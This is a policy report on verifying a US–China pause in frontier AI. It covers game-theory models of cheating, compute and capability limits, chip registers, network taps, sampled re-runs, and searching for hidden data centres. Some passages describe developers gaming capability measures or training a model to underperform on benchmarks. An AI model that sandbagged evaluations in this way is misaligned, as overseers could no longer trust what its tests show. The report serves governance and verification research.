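A pause lowers risk because both countries continue safety research during it. In the model, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause cuts this to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do, so acting together adds very little in the first year. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. A joint pause can last longer, and 24 months of it cuts the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

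### What the two governments would pay for

The agreement is a game in which the leader proposes an amount of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. Monitors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If they discover it within the response window, the other government can restart and the race resumes. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

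Gan assumes that each country's payoff is 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a successful breakout, 1.0 from a race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody were watching. The threat to restart development if the other country cheats is credible because racing has a higher payoff than waiting.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on these payoffs and the length of the window. By the condition derived above, the probability of detecting cheating in time must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the monthly rate of findings, so m must be at least 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

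A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but Gan subtracts 27m from each country's payoff for monitoring, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will accept monitoring that outweighs the gain from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months long, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, deterring cheating would require more monitoring than the countries would accept.

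Compute growth pushes the window towards that limit. In the model each country's compute doubles every six months, even though neither is using it to build better systems. A secret programme that starts in month 24 has just as far to go as one that starts on the first day, but it has 16 times the compute, which makes its own research four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed:

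| Month of the pause | Months to catch the halted leader | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff of a joint pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months, there is some amount of monitoring that both governments would accept and that would keep both from cheating. By month 24, the joint pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so both would refuse it.

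The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

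The main example assumes that the leader can restart instantly. A laboratory idle for a year would surely need longer. Interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that a three-month restart would bring the date forward to about month seven.

Safety research makes the agreement last longer by making cooperation more valuable. Under the agreement, the follower would do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would verify this. In the model, a 36-month pause then carries about a third less risk. With the assumed payoffs, that reduction raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The follower's catch-up time does not fall to that level until month 25.5.

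Halving the cost of monitoring works even better. The game stops applying at month 31.8 because a breakout begun after that could not succeed before the example's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs double, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so the countries never reach an agreement.

Growth in compute shrinks the window, so a pause could also limit that growth. The ten-year proposal to stop making chips that can train frontier models would do roughly that. It would be a much larger commitment than halting training runs, but without it, a five-year pause such as Plan A's would need far cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

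Deterring a breakout also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would accept at the assumed costs gives only a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to deter a rival that calculates as the model assumes. A government worried about a reckless or mistaken rival would want better odds, but those would require more monitoring than both countries would accept.

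### Rivals of equal strength

A follower that relies less on copying leaves the leader less time. A follower with the leader's compute that was still six months behind would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, this would make an agreement between the two countries impossible. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least start.

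If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter this. If a breakout matters only once it opens a larger lead, the other country has until then to respond. Gan finds that an agreement is then possible only if the decisive lead is at least 6.89 months, the critical window. With a decisive lead of six months, cooperation can never be sustained. With nine months, it lasts until month 5.7, and with 12, until month 12.4.

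The United States and China are not close to equal in compute. With IFP's estimates for China (an eight-month lag and a tenth of the compute), Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader gives a catch-up time of about 13 months and an agreement that lasts until about month 15. So the model's main result does not depend entirely on its high estimate of diffusion. The model does suggest that a pause would be harder to sustain if China caught up first, which supports Noahpinion's argument for protecting the American lead. But a larger share of control for the leader would shorten the agreement. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in a renewed race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

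### How far to trust the dates

The window's decline follows from the physical part of the model, but the dates depend on the calibration. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The assumed cost of monitoring covers only resources. It excludes the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors see sensitive sites, which would make governments less willing to accept monitoring. The model also has no false alarms and fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the last date could fall to month 12.4.

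Another assumption is that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. Yet even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example in a cyberattack.

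Finally, verification makes a stable pause possible, which is what "supportable" means here, but the governments would still have to choose it. Even with affordable monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every date, because a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

### If both sides fear losing control

Governments might not be tempted to cheat at all. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat a great power's military could also overwhelm the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. A race would also risk war with the rival and give whoever controlled the system enormous power at home. On this view, a rational government would break an agreement only if it believed the other side was already breaking it, so verification would mainly have to establish some initial trust.

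Even if this is right, a promise is not enough. In an example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So the United States builds it, despite fearing extinction. To stop, it would need good reason to believe that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 percent, and a Chinese promise would not provide that.

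The fear also has to be strong enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. They compare the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning safely. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give the following picture (using their lower setting for uncertainty about the technology):

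| Harm of losing control, compared with the benefit of winning | What the two countries face |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times as large | A prisoner's dilemma |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | A stag hunt |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The countries could do without verification only in the last case. The problem remains when one country is ahead, because the follower has more to gain by racing. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, the follower will join a pause only if losing control would be more than about three times as bad as winning would be good.

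The deciding factor is how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. That evidence comes mostly from Western countries, and Trump dismissed such fears as hoaxes four months after the paper appeared. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that both countries are accelerating their investment while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to preemption, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

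A pause would also forbid many systems that nobody expects to escape control. A government might fear superintelligence and still want a model six months ahead of its rival's for cyber operations. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't cover that case, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Both governments could therefore be tempted to cheat near the current frontier, even if neither would build superintelligence.

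Strong fear can weaken deterrence, because a frightened government may not dare to restart development. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the model's own, a renewed race at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. For the first six months, the agreement would depend on the follower being too frightened to cheat.

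## What each side would declare and how it could be checked

In Gan's model, a roughly one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a secret programme. Inspectors are most likely to catch one at declared sites, where their work would depend on what the agreement limits.

### Choosing a limit

A pause could limit the capabilities of new models, the size of training runs, or the number of chips a country has. A capability limit would fit the purpose best, because the danger comes from capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, would have preferred one. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty that limits the size of training runs instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training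 it.

Tests of finished models are also imprecise. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little with which to set an upper bound. Rates of progress are also hard to measure. METR later investigated Anthropic with unusually deep access and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Nobody could enforce a limit of, say, 1.5 times the earlier pace with estimates this imprecise.

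In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more exact measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, so better predictors have lower scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the models that began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a score that none would go below until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, though it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits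 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki did not specify what improvement in monitoring would be enough, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an agent, which can greatly increase its abilities without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

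| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. To stay under a cap, a developer could make its model look worse than it is, for example by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and teaching the missing skills afterwards.

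Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because they depend on the training data and on how each company splits text into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on a private snapshot of its own code, which it would be unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside each company. This might work for companies that want to cooperate, but a government that wanted to cheat could train a model to do badly on any benchmark.

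Computation is harder to disguise because it takes chips, electricity and time. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They count reinforcement learning as training and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. This largely closes the gap that Kaplan found in perplexity.

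The compute limit is hard to choose. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is already above the proposed limit. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less, so a ban at 10²⁶ would not have stopped most of them. The limit would also have to fall over time. At the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency that IFP reports, a 10²² FLOP run two years from now would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run today.

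A cap on the number of chips would be the simplest to check, since inspectors would only have to count them. But it would slow training without stopping it, so a pause would need a limit on training as well. A cap would still help, because growth in compute shortens the response window in Gan's model. The draft treaty would allow limits on yearly chip production for a similar reason.

### Plan A and the draft treaty

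The two fullest designs for a US–China agreement are the draft treaty and Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Both start with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate existing ones. They would then move these chips into licensed data centres, and each country could send auditors to inspect the other's centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, although it acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects in *Additional research for Plan A*.

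Plan A would mainly slow AI development. Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise together. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI had reached about the level of the most brilliant humans. Plan A therefore depends on measuring capability, which METR finds difficult. Scher and colleagues would instead stop development immediately, potentially for decades.

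The two designs also treat research in opposite ways. Plan A would open it up through "Total Research Transparency". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that outside auditors and rival companies could then test a company's systems in depth, and that this might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. Transparency would also make it easier for new companies to reach the frontier. A commenter on *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the plan, objected that researchers who communicate freely might publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on large clusters would no longer help. Scher and colleagues share that fear and would ban research that could produce such an algorithm.

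| | Plan A | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A capability ceiling that rises over time | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | Nearly all in data centres that both countries audit | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility |
| Research | Open | Restricted where it advances general AI or weakens the checks |
| Checks at the start | Monitoring technology that needs one to two years of preparation | Inspectors on site, with chips switched off where checks fail |

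The draft treaty is the better guide to how a pause could be checked, because it sets a fixed limit and specifies what each country would have to declare.

### Registers and chip counts

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that links them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since otherwise a country could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

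The threshold of 16 is low enough that cheating with unregistered clusters would be slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, operators would also declare all the code and data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

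Checking the register needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, match serial numbers, and install cameras to show that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could begin immediately if they had access. For new chips, monitors would start at the factory and follow each chip to a declared site. This is practical because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips.

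*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a register of chip locations and seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included re-running the work that operators declare. Even a perfect count confirming that 100,000 chips were where they should be would not show whether they were training a forbidden model.

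### Six layers of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into smaller ones. At a declared site, inspectors need to know that the operator described its work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, and that it accounts for all the chips' time. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, drawing on the existing literature and 18 interviews with experts:

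| Layer | What inspectors could learn from it | New technology needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What code and data the chips used | Yes, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Yes, but some versions would fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | Yes, including better ways to interpret readings |
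| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | No |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | No |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the other government did not volunteer | No |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie. The technical layers could give more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues think a cheating state could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress on many open problems.

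A lower limit on training compute covers more of the dangerous models but is much harder to check, because inspectors need more precise evidence. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours and 10²⁶ in about 23 days. To rule out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a 90-day reporting period, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.26 percent of the data centre's capacity, compared with all but 26 percent for a run of 10²⁶.

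### Telling training from inference

The most practical way to separate training from inference may be to make large-scale training physically difficult. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's internal numbers. Serving a chatbot requires much less outside traffic because questions and answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link out. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the hardware would need only minor changes.

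The slow link would not prevent training within a group. At the same speed per chip as before, 128 H100s would take about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 50 years to reach 10²⁶. The method would therefore work much better for a limit near the current frontier than for the one in the draft treaty. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites with less communication, which makes slow links less of an obstacle. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because much of the process is the model generating attempts at a task, which is inference.

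Power meters give cruder evidence. If an operator declares that its chips were idle for a week and the meter shows them near full power, the declaration is false. Distinguishing one busy workload from another is harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could do it from power readings alone against a state that was trying to fool them, although temporary access to the code would help by letting inspectors record the power use of known workloads for comparison. Baker and colleagues would use power readings mainly to estimate total computation and compare it with the declared amount.

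A chip with suitable security features could also sign a record of the software it ran, or show roughly where it was by how quickly it responded to servers around the world. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the reports. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate tamper-resistant processor beside each existing chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use.

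Proof of erasure is meant to show that a chip has kept nothing in memory between jobs. An operator might finish a permitted task but leave a half-trained forbidden model in memory. To rule this out, an inspector can send enough random data to fill the memory and then immediately ask for it back. The chip can return the data correctly only if it has overwritten everything else. The inspector must know how much memory there is, and a hidden storage drive would defeat the test, so someone would still have to look inside the machines.

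### Recording the work and re-running a sample

Network taps would let inspectors check a cluster's work later without seeing most of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every wire carrying information into or out of the cluster. Each tap would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the underlying data. The inspectors would receive the hashes, while the operator would keep the data. If the inspectors later challenged a record, the operator would have to produce data that matched its hash.

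*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the next step, in which the inspectors choose records at random and the operator enters them into a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the operator could attach its own monitor to each tap and see every bit the tap sends out.

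Inspectors would need to re-run surprisingly little. Suppose the log divides a data centre's work into segments, and 1 percent of them belong to a prohibited training run. A randomly chosen segment is innocent with probability 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one prohibited segment among n is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If inspectors check 300 segments, their chance of detecting cheating is about 95 percent, whether the log holds a hundred thousand segments or a hundred million. They would need only 39 segments to reach the 32 percent chance that deters cheating in Gan's main example, provided they drew and re-ran them within the response window.

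Inspectors must sample more segments to catch smaller violations. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one prohibited segment, they need a sample of roughly three divided by the prohibited share. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 0.26 percent of the quarter's capacity, so inspectors would need about 1,150 segments. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need about ten.

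All these figures depend on the log being complete. The simplest way for an operator to cheat would be to leave the prohibited work out of the log, and then sampling would not find it, however large the sample. Inspectors would need to use the taps to find traffic missing from the log, and the power meters to find electricity use that the declared work did not explain. But a tap can miss information, for instance when it is encoded in the timing of ordinary messages.

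The operator must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will draw, or it could falsify all the others. Hashes help because they commit the operator to its records before the draw. The draw must be one that neither government can influence.

Even a random sample is useful only if inspectors can recognise a violation. Re-running a segment shows that the recorded code and data produce the recorded result, but not what the result was for. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an open problem. If inspectors recognised only half of the prohibited segments they drew, a sample of 300 would give a 78 percent chance of detecting a violation instead of 95 percent.

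Checks could also raise false alarms, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on two honest runs. Chips may add and round numbers in a different order each time. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide violations within that margin.

### What engineers have built so far

By late 2026, engineers had started to test these ideas on real hardware, though at a very small scale. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running samples on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs that allows for slight differences between honest runs. The firm is also working on power analysis, network traffic hashing, and memory wipes, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

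Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed to find out whether such methods survive an attack. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it. This is the more informative of the two projects because that team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's article gives no results from either project. Without results, the projects show that engineers can assemble the equipment, but not that it would catch a state determined to cheat or work across a data centre with 100,000 chips.

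Amodo also says that engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims to prioritise. Proving that chips ran only inference may take different tools from proving that a training run followed an agreed plan. Some of the tools depend on which rule the governments choose, so the dispute over perplexity is a practical problem for engineers.

The larger American government programmes are still proposals. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes and organise hardware testbeds, prize competitions and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends separate research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. The data centre would be the most valuable of these proposals because it would reveal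 problems that do not arise in a single rack.

### Whether inspectors can stand in for the technology

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could count chips without relying on the chips to report their own location, and could examine cables for forbidden connections instead of using software to detect them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also puts physical security first. Guards and inspectors would make sure the taps were wired correctly, so the design would not depend on tamper-proof seals alone.

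The argument is strongest for chips that are switched off. A power meter and regular visits can show that a rack is not running, whatever software it holds. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared sites to be sufficient partly because, in the worst case, someone can cut the power to the whole building. For the other checks, they rely largely on Scher and colleagues' design, so their judgement is not independent evidence that those checks work.

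Access helps much less with chips that are running. A person standing beside a server cannot see what it is computing, and re-running its work requires a computing facility that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Permanent inspectors might also learn more than they need to verify the agreement.

A pause could therefore begin with a crude system in which each country keeps the chips it needs for inference in small groups with slow external links and switches off the rest. This would be fairly convincing for a limit near the frontier, but it would leave expensive hardware idle and might interrupt services the pause was meant to allow. A lower limit would require both countries to switch off more chips.

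The crude system would have to last until better tools were ready, which the AI Futures Project expects to take one to two years. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain cooperation for only about 19 months, so tools that took two years would arrive too late unless the governments began building them before the pause.

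## What could be hidden from inspectors

These checks apply only to chips that a government has declared, so a government that wanted to cheat could train its forbidden model at an undeclared site. Suppose inspectors were certain to catch any violation at a declared site but had only a 10 percent chance of finding an undeclared site in time. The government would choose the undeclared site, and its chance of being caught would be 10 percent, well below the 32 percent that deters cheating in Gan's main example.

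Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping declared sites within the rules, making sure new chips go only to declared sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less compute, because smaller sites leave fewer traces. Yet the eight proposals they compared concentrate on declared sites.

### Counting the world's chips

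Investigators would start their search for hidden chips with records. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Investigators can therefore estimate how many chips exist and subtract those they can locate. If monitors also tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow, and investigators would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

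Many frontier AI chips are currently unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million untraced. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the chips.

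The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. Colossus 1, one of the largest American AI clusters, has 200,000, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*.

Smuggling shows how wrong such accounts can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways, from allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and from reports on the number and size of dealers in China's grey market. The allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI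 puts between 10 and 80 percent.

Under an agreement, China would have to declare its smuggled chips along with the rest, and inspectors could count the declared chips. But to detect undeclared chips, the United States would need its own estimate of China's total, and the smuggled part of that estimate is uncertain by more than a million chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total an unanswered question.

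Hidden chips would also stay useful for a long time. IFP finds that developers have kept using older generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. In a pause, hidden chips could stay competitive for longer, since a rival that kept to the agreement would not be training on newer ones.

### Looking for buildings

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of it. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd. Smaller sites would be less conspicuous, since one with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only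 the sort of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This relies on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not prove that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public literature.

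Electricity records are less distinctive. A data centre's consumption hardly varies between day and night, unlike that of most offices and shops, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Analysts could therefore use the records to list places to examine, then compare that list with satellite images and the register.

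A government can photograph another country by satellite without permission, but it needs access to that country's airspace to fly aircraft over it and the cooperation of its utilities to get electricity records. An agreement could therefore make the search much stronger than either government could manage alone. Satellite images would also help check what governments declare. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with public announcements about them and found inconsistencies at both.

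These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say concealment has not been studied enough. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise reports that nobody had seriously investigated whether monitors could detect such sites. Public research therefore gives no reliable probability of finding a site that a capable government is trying to hide.

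### What a site of that size could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, or roughly 10²⁵ a month. The other rows in this table scale that figure up or down:

| H100-equivalents | Operations a month | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10²³ | 10 months | 80 years |
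| 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 1 month |

The draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be very hard to enforce at undeclared sites. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and satellite images might not distinguish it from a hotel. A limit of 10²⁶ is more realistic, since a site too small for satellites to find reliably would need most of a year to reach it.

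But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so 10,000 hidden chips could perform the computation for a typical one in under ten months. However, developing such a model takes far more computation than its final training run, because developers also run many experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 66 times as many as this hypothetical site. A secret programme of this size could follow a known training method but would struggle to develop a new one.

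Frontier runs may also come to need more power than small sites can supply. IFP cites a projection that a single run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, at least 400 times the power of a 10-megawatt site. A pause would stop that growth at declared sites, so a small secret programme would no longer fall further behind them.

### People who know

A secret programme needs engineers, technicians and officials, any of whom might reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and intelligence-gathering probably the best ways to detect covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards like those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial crime, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The SEC's programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

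A cheating government's risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. If each of 200 people independently had about a 1 in 520 chance of exposing the programme within a year, there would be a 32 percent chance that at least one would do so, which is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. But the chances would not be independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and could punish anyone who talked.

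The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. It also allows short-notice inspections of any facility, which the host country has no right to refuse. Scher would adapt this for AI through international search warrants, with a judge the host country had agreed to. But governments have never used the right to short-notice inspections, so the convention is evidence that states can accept such a rule, not of how they would behave when a rival invoked it.

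Spying can start without an agreement. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to map where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute, as they already track nuclear material. It recommends combining informants, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip sales records. Agencies would need to do much of this before a pause, because most of the technical checks would not be ready if an agreement were reached soon.

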